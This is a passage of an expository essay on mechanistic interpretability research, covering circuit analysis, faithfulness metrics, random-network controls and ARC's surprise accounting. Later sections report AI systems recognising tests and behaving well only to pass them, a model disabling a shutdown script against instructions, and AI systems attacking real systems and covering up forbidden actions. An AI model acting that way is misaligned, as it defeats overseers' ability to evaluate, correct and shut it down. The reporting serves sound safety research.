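2. Swap in the part's activations from another input. The output should change in the particular way the explanation predicts.
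3. Predict new cases, including some where the model should fail.
4. Beat a control. The same method shouldn't explain an untrained network equally well.
5. Beat rival explanations that fit the same evidence.

### Who gets the drink?

The most studied circuit in any language model is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences like this. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 is about 35.

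Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, drops any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the gap between the two names' scores.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and save the output of one head.
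3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of that head's own, let the model compute the rest, and see how much the gap shrinks.

They also limited each swap to particular routes through the model, such as the one from a head directly to the final scores. Three heads in the late layers mattered most on that route. These heads gave 59 percent of their attention to "Mary" on average and copied the name they attended to, so the team called them name movers. Working backwards, the team found four heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and earlier heads that detect that "John" has appeared before. The full circuit has 26 heads.

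Swapping can also show what kind of information a head passes on. The heads that detect the repetition might pass on the name "John" or the place where it first appeared. When the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the name first appeared in a different place, the gap shrank by at least 88 percent as much as when they disrupted the four steering heads directly. With outputs from sentences that had a different name in the same place, it shrank by less than 8 percent as much as with direct disruption. The heads therefore mainly pass on a position, which simply removing them could not have shown.

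Removing parts can be misleading. When the team removed all the name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their function. The team selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Someone relying on removal alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests on the same circuit whether models really repair themselves in this way, varying the strength of the swap instead of making it all or nothing.

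### What the 87 percent means

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with that head's average over sentences with three different names. They used the average rather than zero because later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output. The average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes which name it is. The gap was then 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. They left all the feedforward layers in place, so the 26 heads weren't doing the task alone.

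The 87 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simpler circuit came closer to the full model's gap. That circuit, which left out the backup heads and some others, was within 0.1 of the gap, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. The larger circuit matched the model more closely than the simpler one did when the team removed random sets of heads from both circuit and model. But when the team searched for the sets that would make the larger circuit and the model differ most, they found one that produced a difference of 3.09, almost as much as the original gap.

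Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, then repeated the test with small changes to the procedure. For example, they removed connections instead of whole heads, or used the activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. The version they thought best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

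The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the score varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average and still describe it badly on many individual sentences.

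This doesn't refute the circuit, since several other experiments support the name movers. But a percentage like this means little unless the researchers say exactly what they removed, what they put in its place and how they averaged.

### Mentioning Mary twice

If GPT-2 small excludes names that appear twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over a bottle of milk. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate stayed below 1 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

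This prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. It was also only half right. With both names repeated, the three-step procedure has no name left to output and should do no better than chance, but the model still usually chose "Mary".

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on similar sentences:

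| Mentions of Mary | Gap in the full model | Gap in the circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the full model on sentences that the circuit's supposed procedure can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to remove everything outside the circuit. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a route to the heads that detect repetition, because the other routes hardly mattered in the original sentences. The test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" also appears twice, which can interfere with the full model's answer.

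They then looked for new circuits for these sentences and found that the model reused every head in the original circuit, with some added connections. So the original list of heads still applied to these sentences, but the three-step description of what the heads do didn't.

A prediction is a good test only if whoever makes it doesn't already know the answer. This also applies to the AI agents that now do some interpretability research. An agent asked to rediscover the indirect object circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the circuit, including the roles of the main heads, when simply asked about it.

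### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity seemed related to the people's emotions. The analysis had checked many spots without allowing for coincidence. If someone checks 1,000 spots with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 will look meaningful by chance.

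*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so none of these explanations can describe a learned mechanism.

The remedy it proposes is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculate:

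p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But the trained model did not score significantly better than the random copies at any layer. A random network still turns the word "awful" into much the same numbers each time, so a probe can learn to recognise the word without relying on anything else the network does with it. BERT may well represent sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, but the probes' accuracy was poor evidence that it does.

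Another test supported a weaker version of the finding. Probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. They explained about 45 percent of the variation from the token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers improved it slightly and were clearly better than the random ones by the end. The trained layers do improve the model's representation of location, but much of that representation was already in the token vectors.

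### Autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised versions of each. In some of the randomised versions, the weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

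The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked as activating the feature were marked correctly. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so there was no consistent pattern to find, and the scores fell to about chance. Sample features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while some from this control scored 0.46, 0.50 and 0.57.

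Random networks scored so well because their features tend to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them very easy to describe. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The score therefore measures how well a description fits a feature, and a high score is weak evidence that the model learned that feature in training.

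An average description score, which people often use to compare autoencoders, can't show that a method has found what a model learned. But Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The evidence for their Arabic-script feature also goes beyond a good description, because turning the feature up made the model write in Arabic script.

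### 45,543 explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass every test run so far. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, because the evidence doesn't identify a single explanation.

The logical operation XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One procedure checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether only A is on or only B is on:

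| A | B | At least one on | Not both on | Only A on | Only B on | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are identical, so finding out which procedure a network uses requires looking at the steps between input and output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation. On average, 536 different interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

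They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. They tested every match by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure, so two different procedures passed the swap test in the same network.

Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. That gives some hope for language models, which do a huge number of things with the same weights, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can count their circuits. Méloux and colleagues also tested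 a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Better tests or useful explanations?

One pragmatic response is that if many explanations fit, people should choose whichever is most useful for predicting or controlling the network, and stop asking which is true. Another response is that the tests were too weak to distinguish true explanations from false ones.

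A common way to test an explanation is to delete the neurons it leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that several different explanations can pass this test. Suppose neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we delete B, A still gives the right output, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. So does B alone, and so does the pair. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A in the same way, which leaves the pair.

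The complaint about weak tests is therefore the stronger response. When two explanations predict different results for an intervention, researchers can try it and see what happens, which is far easier in a neural network than in a brain or an economy. Usefulness can't replace that experiment, because an explanation may be useful in every case people have tried and wrong about the one that matters for safety. Choosing the more useful explanation makes sense when both predict the same result for every intervention, as the two standard formulations of classical mechanics do, even though they describe the world differently.

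Stricter tests haven't solved the problem, though. The 159 matches for XOR had passed the swap test, one of the stricter ones in use. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations.

Researchers can make more progress with narrower claims. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many attention heads are enough to carry the answer in the indirect object task. They swapped in activations from a second sentence and counted how often the model switched to that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture and a shared training recipe, differing only in their random starting point, needed two each, and in each model only one of the 10,296 possible pairs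 was enough. This precise question had a single answer, although some of the five models needed three heads under a stricter threshold.

They also worked out how much evidence such a claim requires. Let D be the average amount of information that one intervention gives for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false. To keep the chance of a false claim below α, researchers need on average at least:

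number of interventions = ln(1/α) / D

With α at 5 percent and D at 0.01, the experiment needs about 300 repetitions. If D is zero, repeating the experiment can't distinguish the two mechanisms. He and colleagues used this method to certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. This is an advance in rigour, but the claims are modest. Knowing that two heads are enough to carry an answer doesn't explain how the model computed it.

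### The Donkey Kong transistor

We can't check an explanation of a language model against the right answer, because nobody knows it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by testing neuroscience's methods on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

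First they removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation.

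Recording the transistors' activity was no better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a brain cell might respond to light, but none of those Jonas and Kording examined directly helped set that brightness. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors at once picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but finding these gave little idea of how the chip processes information. None of the methods produced anything close to the account engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

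Kording and Lillicrap later argued that people should study how networks learn, and this experiment helps explain why. Its measurements were accurate and repeatable, but they didn't provide an explanation. The Donkey Kong transistor is also a reason to be careful when labelling neurons and features, because a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being dedicated to it.

The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip, and a trained network may be organised very differently. Jonas and Kording also had the chip run whole games, and they write that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The indirect object task is closer to a single repeated operation, and swapping activations reveals more than removing parts. Still, people have little reason to trust a method on an unknown mechanism if it can't recover a known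 one.

Researchers can now run this check by writing a short program and compiling it into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues used a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In an earlier study, three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, partly because of a connection that carries only each character's position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another text has no effect, because the third character is third in every text. Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by swapping values, as the methods themselves did, and had all three methods test individual connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. A compiled program is much tidier than a trained model, and even here the correct circuit depended on whether working out a character's position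 counted as part of the task.

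## Measuring how much of a model has been explained

An explanation can pass every available test and still cover only a small part of a model. Three attention heads are enough to carry the answer when GPT-2 small predicts who gets the drink, but the model has 144 heads and can do many other things. To say how much of a model they have explained, researchers need a unit for measuring explanations and some idea of what would count as a complete one.

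The most exact proposal comes from *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about very small networks by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Under this proposal, an explanation of a model is an estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from its structure. Running the model on 1,000 examples and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, often a good one, but it doesn't explain anything. An estimate deduced from the structure can still be poor. For example, someone who knows only that a model chooses between ten options could estimate that it is right 10 percent of the time.

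A model's performance is worth explaining because training selected the model for it. If someone can deduce from the weights alone that the model will be right 95 percent of the time, they have explained what training achieved.

### Surprise in bits

ARC scores these estimates with surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. The score is a sum:

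total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

The first term counts every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, and the second measures how unexpected the model's actual performance still is.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gets 13,000 inputs right in a row. Someone who expected it to guess would be surprised by 1 bit each time, or 13,000 bits in total. Testing all 13,000 inputs and calling the list of results an explanation wouldn't reduce this total, because each result in the list would itself be a 1-bit surprise. The bits would only move from the surprise that remains after the explanation to the surprise within the explanation. An explanation that gets the total down to 40 bits gives a reason for the right answers.

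ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. If only one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) random settings of the weights would perform this well, training did about 40 bits of optimization. An explanation that relies on more coincidences than training selected for has probably missed something that several of those coincidences have in common.

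### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each:

new neurons = ReLU(A × old neurons + B × next number)

scores = C × final neurons

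A, B and C are the weights, and the highest score marks the position that the network picks.

The simplest network that the post works through has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC's researchers wrote a perfect version by hand, using only weights of 1 and −1. If it reads 3 and then 1, the neurons take these values:

| Step | First neuron | Second neuron |
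|---|---|---|
| After reading 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After reading 1, before ReLU | −3 + 1 = −2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 2 |

The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the second position's score is the second neuron minus the first, or 2. So the network picks the second position, which holds the 1. For any two numbers x and y, the scores are y − x and x − y, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

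The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores is always p × x − q × y, where p and q are positive but differ between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, it only matters whether p or q is larger. The other two regions contain the line where x equals y, so p and q have to be almost equal there, and they match to within about one part in 2,048.

ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

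| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of p and q is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That p and q match to one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The explanation also predicts the error rate. Each pair of numbers can be treated as a point on a plane. A mismatch of one part in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the correct one by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only in the two wedges between the lines, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian of the full 2π. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should make one error in about 13,000 inputs (2π × 2,048). Its measured error rate is very close to this, which leaves almost no surprise in the second term.

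This took only a handful of calculations, whereas getting as close by running the network on random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC's researchers are fairly comfortable calling it a full understanding, because training probably had to make p and q almost equal. But they judged this plausible without measuring how much optimization the training had done. The only firm limit they mention is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each of the ten weights were stored in 32 bits.

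### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking each region separately works for a tiny network, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. ARC's next example, a network with four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and they think they understand the network more or less fully. They also built by hand an improved version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

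The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters and takes ten numbers as input. Its output is correct 95.3 percent of the time, and nobody fully understands why.

ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the network's neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum, and others track the largest number with an earlier one left out. Leaving numbers out helps to find the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is still 9 if we leave out either the 3 or the 7. If we leave out the 9, the largest is 7, the number the network has to locate.

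The researchers extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that is right 99 percent of the time. But building a network that solves the same problem doesn't explain the trained one. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. They had not worked out 11 of the trained neurons, most of which have too many connections to describe simply. Their descriptions of the other five were approximate, and the errors mattered more in the more complicated neurons. They could not deduce the 95.3 percent figure from what they knew, so by their own standard the explanation is incomplete.

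ARC posted a challenge based on this network that requires less than full understanding. The task is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random sampling would with the same amount of computing. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 2.9 million and typically give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. The method has to do at least as well as sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, because a single good estimate could be luck. ARC would consider success on most of its larger models a major research breakthrough.

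Seven months later, nobody seemed to have succeeded. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, the abstract of a talk on August 31, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult to achieve and mentioned no solution. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, would have been among the first to hear of one.

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating average performance, but it is bad at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it. An estimate deduced from the weights wouldn't depend on a test triggering the failure. This is why ARC cares so much about matching sampling. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton offers a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the principle that estimates deduced from the weights can always match sampling.

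ARC's researchers think their field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the small networks trained on those tasks. Small networks may be unusually messy for their size, and a large model might divide its work more cleanly. Even so, researchers can't yet account for a network with 432 parameters, so they are a long way from accounting for one with a trillion.

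### Proofs instead of estimates

ARC's estimates can be wrong because they come from reasoning about what is likely. Jason Gross and colleagues instead measure understanding with mathematical proofs, which guarantee their conclusions. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models and says proofs can measure how much compression someone has achieved.

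A proof in this sense guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Suppose a model has to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous and requires no understanding. A one-line proof could show only that the accuracy is at least zero. Someone who knows how the model works can write a fairly short proof of a fairly high figure. For example, they might show that the model always attends most to the largest number, and then only have to check what happens when two numbers are close together.

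Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, comparing 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model better led to higher guaranteed accuracy.

Their main difficulty was small errors that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. If a model has 100 such errors of 0.01 each, the worst case is a total error of 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. ARC's method can assume they cancel unless there is reason to think otherwise, so it gives tighter estimates than a proof but no guarantee. For a large language model, with billions of small errors, a worst-case proof would probably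 guarantee nothing useful.

### Percentages of different things

Nobody can yet apply either method to a large language model, but people still publish figures for how much of one they understand.

Some of these figures come from sparse autoencoders. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the loss rises. They often report the result as "loss recovered", the share of the loss increase from zeroing the activations that the reconstruction avoids.

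The share of loss recovered can greatly overstate how much of a model has been explained. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94, which is what DeepMind's scaling formula gives for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and that its loss rises to 6 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.18 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The share recovered is then (6 − 2.18) / (6 − 1.94), or 94 percent. But the same formula gives a loss of 2.18 for a model with a tenth of the parameters trained on a tenth of the tokens, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power. The missing 6 percent could therefore include most of what makes the large model better than a much weaker one.

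In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This result covers one layer, and it only measures how much information the features preserve. An autoencoder could preserve all of that information without anyone knowing what any feature means or how the model computes it.

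Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work is best taken as an expert's judgement of how much remains to be understood, rather than a measurement. Neither the AlgZoo post nor the abstract of Hilton's August talk gives a calculation for it, though it fits ARC's experience with small networks.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not calculate their figure of less than a thousandth, which is relative to what Deep Blue's engineers knew about their program. In the same supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. The hundredfold range makes their uncertainty clear. This second estimate measures progress toward a practical goal, which someone might reach without the kind of knowledge Deep Blue's engineers had.

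These figures, along with two from earlier research, are shares of very different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of | How people arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 90 percent (Cammarata) | The positive and negative poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audit of whether each has one main job |
| About a quarter (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts the team tried to trace in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The researchers' own sense of whether the graph was satisfying |
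| About a tenth (Gao and colleagues) | The computing power used to train GPT-4 | Measured loss after reconstructing one layer |
| Less than 0.1 percent (Yudkowsky and Soares) | What Deep Blue's engineers knew about its numbers | Judgement |
| Less than 0.01 percent (Hilton) | How the best models work | Judgement |

No formula converts one of these measures into another. Someone who can translate 90 percent of the words in a contract may still not know who owes money to whom. Cammarata and Hilton could therefore both be right. Readers learn very little from a headline claiming that researchers understand 90 percent or 0.01 percent of a model unless they know what the percentage refers to.

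In principle, bits of surprise could provide a common scale. Researchers could state how surprising a model's performance is in bits and what share of those bits they have explained. But this requires an estimate of the model's performance deduced from its weights, and nobody has one for a large language model that is better than a guess.

### Working with partial knowledge

The two best-known industry teams in this field no longer treat a complete explanation as their main goal. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their turn to practical problems in AI safety on December 1, 2025, and gave several reasons for it.

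The team was disappointed with how much progress ambitious research had made, including its own. Autoencoders still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders captured concepts that had previously been part of the error, so the error had contained information and not just noise. It was also hard to know what an improvement meant. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error, but says it learned far more from testing whether autoencoders were useful for particular tasks.

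The models had changed too. They now work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace but also much more worth investigating. The team still considers ambitious research a worthwhile bet among several, but thinks that most researchers who want to make AI safer would achieve more by solving practical problems.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

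Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. They computed it as the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the direction associated with being tested, the model behaved badly about 8 percent of the time. The tests had therefore not been measuring what their designers intended, and the researchers showed this without knowing how the model recognises a test.

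The 8 percent isn't the true rate of misaligned behaviour, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The direction might also have included something that made the model behave worse, though Nanda and colleagues don't think it did. They point out that autoencoders, despite all the work put into them, did no better than the steering vector.

Sometimes a model's behaviour can be explained without looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation was enough to fix the behaviour,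 but it doesn't describe the mechanism that produced it.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science by studying how models think at different levels of abstraction.

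Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If people can learn less from what models write, they need ways to inspect the activations. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did this, and Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into finding out.

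Partial knowledge has been useful in other audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their method for describing activations in English and had them investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. They did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so someone who only asked such a model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

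Some researchers think the practical turn is a mistake. One reader of the post by Nanda and colleagues replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away from the work. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. But they think it is unlikely to be neglected, because many researchers prefer it. That seems a fair reply for the field as a whole, but it becomes weaker as more of the large teams turn to practical work.

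### The argument that no short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks a full mechanistic explanation was the wrong goal from the start. He and Hiscott made this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in May 2025, a month after Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track towards something like a very precise MRI scan of a model.

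Their main argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's in 2019, is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp can't capture what a large model does. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can only grasp something like a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

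They add that any summary short enough to understand has to leave out unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and dangerous failures often occur in them. So an explanation could be right about nearly every case and still be useless for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier interpretability research. A popular method for showing which parts of a picture influenced a classifier gave almost the same results after researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

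They would rather study models the way meteorologists study weather, without following every molecule. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is partly arguing for his own research. But the steering vector that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 was a similar tool, and it worked better than anything from breaking the model into features.

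The argument about length counts strongly against a one-paragraph explanation of a language model, but much less against a long one. Nobody can keep the whole Linux kernel in mind, but a programmer can look up what any part of it does. An explanation of a language model could likewise fill a library, as long as people could find and understand the part they needed.

ARC's standard doesn't require the explanation to be short either. Total surprise only has to be as small as the amount of optimization that went into the model, and that amount could be enormous for a leading model. ARC's researchers describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability, because a computer might find and use an explanation that no person reads. Such an explanation could also include the unusual cases, though people would have to trust the computer's use of it.

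Hendrycks and Hiscott's best point is the one about unusual cases, and it is a good reason not to rely on a partial explanation for safety. But it also applies to representation engineering, which summarises a model even more roughly than a circuit does. The comparison with weather has a similar problem. Physicists can ignore individual molecules in a gas because the molecules of each substance are alike and their average behaviour is what matters. But training gives each neuron in a network different weights, and an auditor may need to know about one rare combination of neurons.

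Their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too harsh now, given the audits of Claude. Nanda and colleagues had reasons to be disappointed, but they still list several things the field has learned, such as how models detect whether they can recall facts about a person. They think networks have some structure that people can read, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure and very little on the tail. If networks are like this, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the tail, while Cammarata's more hopeful view of neurons may fit the readable structure.

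Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned in 2026 to lead it, defends the ambitious goal in ARC's *Returning to ARC*. He notes that anyone can test GPT-5.6 on random maths problems and find that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict that success rate by analysing how the model works. In mathematics and physics, by contrast, people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the belief behind this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks trained networks are more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but not different in kind.

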